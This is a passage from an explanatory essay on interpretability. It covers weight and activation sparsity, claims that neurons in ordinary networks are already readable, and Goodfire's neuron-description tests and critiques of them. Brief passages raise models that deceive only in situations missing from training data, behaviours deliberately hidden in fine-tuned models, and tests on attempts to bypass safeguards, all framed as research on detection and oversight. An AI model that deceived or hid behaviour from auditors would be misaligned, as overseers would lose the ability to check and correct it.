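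How much compute this saves depends on how narrow the behaviour is. A model has to understand some chemistry to decide whether to refuse a chemistry question, and the same is true of every other subject in which it might refuse. Deception may be broader still, since it can involve what is true, what the listener believes and what the model is trying to achieve. A sparse model would need all of this knowledge to match the dense one, but would then require a lot of compute.

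The training text also matters, because a bridge learns to match the dense model on the examples it sees. If the dense model deceives people only in circumstances missing from that text, the sparse version can match it perfectly in training and still lack the mechanism that causes the deception.

### Sparsifying a finished model

Making an existing model sparse would take much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. In the vision transformers discussed earlier, removing weights after training did not make the circuits smaller, which is a bad sign. But Gao and colleagues' models also start out dense, and they learn while the limit on nonzero weights tightens. Long further training under a gradually stricter limit could therefore work where simple removal fails, though it would use up some of the savings.

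Attention is another target. In an ordinary attention head, each token can draw on every earlier one. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head has about 500,000 pairs of tokens, most of which contribute little. Further training that pushed the small shares of attention to exactly zero would leave fewer routes for information between tokens. A person could then see which earlier word a head had used, a detail that was lost from some of Drori's pruned circuits. But sparse attention doesn't reduce the number of weights that compute the queries and keys, so it would be easier to see which tokens a head attends to than to work out why.

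Gao and colleagues hope that sparse experts would reduce superposition, by analogy with their finding that weight-sparse models can have more active neurons before those neurons become polysemantic. They think experts might similarly allow more nonzero weights. For example, a model with 128 experts of 20 million nonzero weights each would have 2.56 billion nonzero weights, and a token that used eight experts would pass through 160 million. Each expert would be within the size range that Gao and colleagues have interpreted, but the eight together would not. The Command A+ results are a reason to doubt that anyone could study the experts one at a time.

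### The claim that ordinary networks are already legible

Brain-like constraints would be less necessary if ordinary networks were already readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that they mostly are, but presented this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped find some of the examples that persuaded researchers that networks were not readable.

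The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this for superposition, believing that the dog neurons together stored the car feature for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination, and nobody appears to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

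In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same data and model size, but added architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the old design had made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools had made them look even harder to interpret.

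Cammarata also trained the network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Superposition predicts that smaller networks pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is the most informative experiment in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. However, the experiment used image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks used superposition when features were rare, and text may contain many more rare features than a standard set of photographs.

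Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles", much as Lin and colleagues labelled each neuron in a sparse model twice. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. By contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure.

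The new figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job expands to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the neuron got its meanings, but someone who sees it fire still can't tell from that alone which meaning is present. Cammarata says the percentages depend on the chosen threshold and should be a broad guide at most.

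### How Goodfire tested single neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed measurements from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and each of its neurons computes

activation = σ(p) × q

where p and q are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and σ is the smooth relative of the ReLU that Liu and colleagues used. When p is very negative, σ(p) is almost zero and the neuron is silent, so p works as a gate. Since q can have either sign, the activation can too.

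They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each a different function the neuron performs. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic. This part of the analysis includes random directions as a baseline, which matters because a method that found tidy functions in arbitrary mixtures of neurons would tell us little about neurons.

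Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
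- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even with the 95% accuracy figure, most of the passages the judge flags could be wrong if the neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it fires strongly in 1 passage out of 100 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. The description "sports" would separate passages that activate a tennis neuron from random passages very well, but not from passages about football. The simulation test is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and the description still captures most of the neuron's effect.

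The descriptions mainly cover strong activations, those in roughly the top or bottom 3%. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem with softmax linear units, whose neurons had clean strong responses but messy weak ones. Tigges and colleagues partly address this by showing through pruning that the model depends much less on the weak activations. But the average increase in loss doesn't show how the damage is distributed. If the model's loss is 2.0 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or the loss could rise by 5.8 on just 1% of tokens, making the right token about 330 times less likely in those cases. Even if the rise is spread evenly, it is not negligible. If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, the pruned model predicts text about as well as one trained with a little over half the compute.

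### The same pruning in 23 models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the pruning test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons it has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
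| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's account. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is still about 20 times higher. Accounting for everything it does with a single token would require understanding about 286,000 neurons.

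inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's pruning figure leaves something out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues did not prune it. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen by the router, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit on loss. That is still sparse, but noticeably less so.

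Neurons inside experts may look cleaner partly because the router limits the text each neuron processes. When inneratom-ai measured how selective neurons were in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with a standard clustering algorithm in place of the router's sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

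A particular output depends on far fewer neurons than the whole prediction does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through ordinary neurons and found them as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. This is a reason not to train a second network just to decompose the first. But matching sparse autoencoders doesn't guarantee small circuits. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method based on sparse autoencoders that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

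### Readable neurons joined by tangled connections

A neuron can look polysemantic because people judge it by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model activates on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", the name shared by the tool, John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author. Automated descriptions of when the neuron activates don't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

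Even if neurons are this clean, superposition could still be present elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons, because the stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also points out that Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which splits a dense model's weights into simple parts, found fewer active parts in the feedforward layers than there are neurons. If there were many more computations than neurons, we would expect the method to find more active parts than neurons, not fewer.

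On this view, each neuron has a clear role but reads its inputs from a crowded channel, and many of its weights only compensate for the crowding. The Dragon Hatchling had the same problem: its neurons were fairly readable, but its connections consisted mostly of interference. This view would also explain how Goodfire can describe most neurons in an ordinary model while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe under 1% of the weights in Pythia-70m by their strictest test. Those results come from very different models, so the explanation is only a possibility.

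Limits on activity are supposed to give neurons clear meanings, so they would add little to a model whose neurons already have them. But a label on every neuron doesn't show how the neurons produce a decision. Weight sparsity might still be worth having even if Cammarata is right, mainly because it also reduces the number of connections between neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, one of the critics quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025.

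### Which inputs and which models

Someone checking a model for danger cares most about unusual situations, and neurons may be harder to describe there than in ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying several other kinds:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- random gibberish;
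- rare tokens that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and similar documents that developers emphasise in training;
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

testingthewaters also proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt does. A neuron that fires on text about bombs tells an overseer very little if the overseer can already see that the text is about bombs.

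There is some evidence on the cases that matter for safety. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing activity along a neuron's output direction steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in the fine-tuned model. This is a harder and more relevant test than describing neurons on ordinary text. However, if a dangerous behaviour arose during pretraining, there would be no clean original to compare against.

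Tests based on switching off parts of a network can also make almost any explanation look good. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a study in which brain-scan software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Drori showed the same danger in sparse models with the nonsense task. Goodfire's pruning is less exposed to this than Drori's because it keeps the most active neurons instead of searching for a set that gives the right answer. But it shows only that a few neurons carry most of the signal on each token. The other tests are needed to check whether the descriptions of those neurons are correct.

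All of these language-model results come from models whose weights are public. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't check whether the neurons in those models look the same. testingthewaters expects at least some of the findings to apply to them, perhaps until companies adopt a fully recurrent design.

### Observations that would separate the two views

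The most direct comparison would apply Goodfire's agents to a constrained model and a dense one with the same pretraining loss. Korznikov and colleagues found a large gap in a similar comparison, but they used small models and a simpler describer. If the gap disappeared with better tools or larger models, limiting activity would have little further benefit. If it remained, constrained neurons would be easier to interpret than ordinary ones, though ordinary ones would still be readable.

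Running the new tools on old models would also help. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could explain them, and the median was 0. If Goodfire's agents could describe those neurons, the low scores were mostly due to the tools. If they couldn't, it would be worth finding out what makes neurons in newer or larger models easier to explain. Studying language models across the 300-fold range of sizes that Cammarata used would test superposition more directly, by showing whether neurons in the smallest models cover broad categories or arbitrary mixtures.

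Explanations like the V shape need testing on new images, because a person can find something in common between almost any two things. If the neuron detects a V, it should respond to other V shapes in images without cats or cars, and respond less to a cat whose face is turned away.

To test whether connections need to be sparse, a researcher could label the neurons in a dense model and then use its weights to predict what it will get wrong, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. If such predictions were regularly right, there would be much less reason to make weights sparse. If the labels were good but the predictions still failed, the remaining problem would be in the connections, which sparse training changes.
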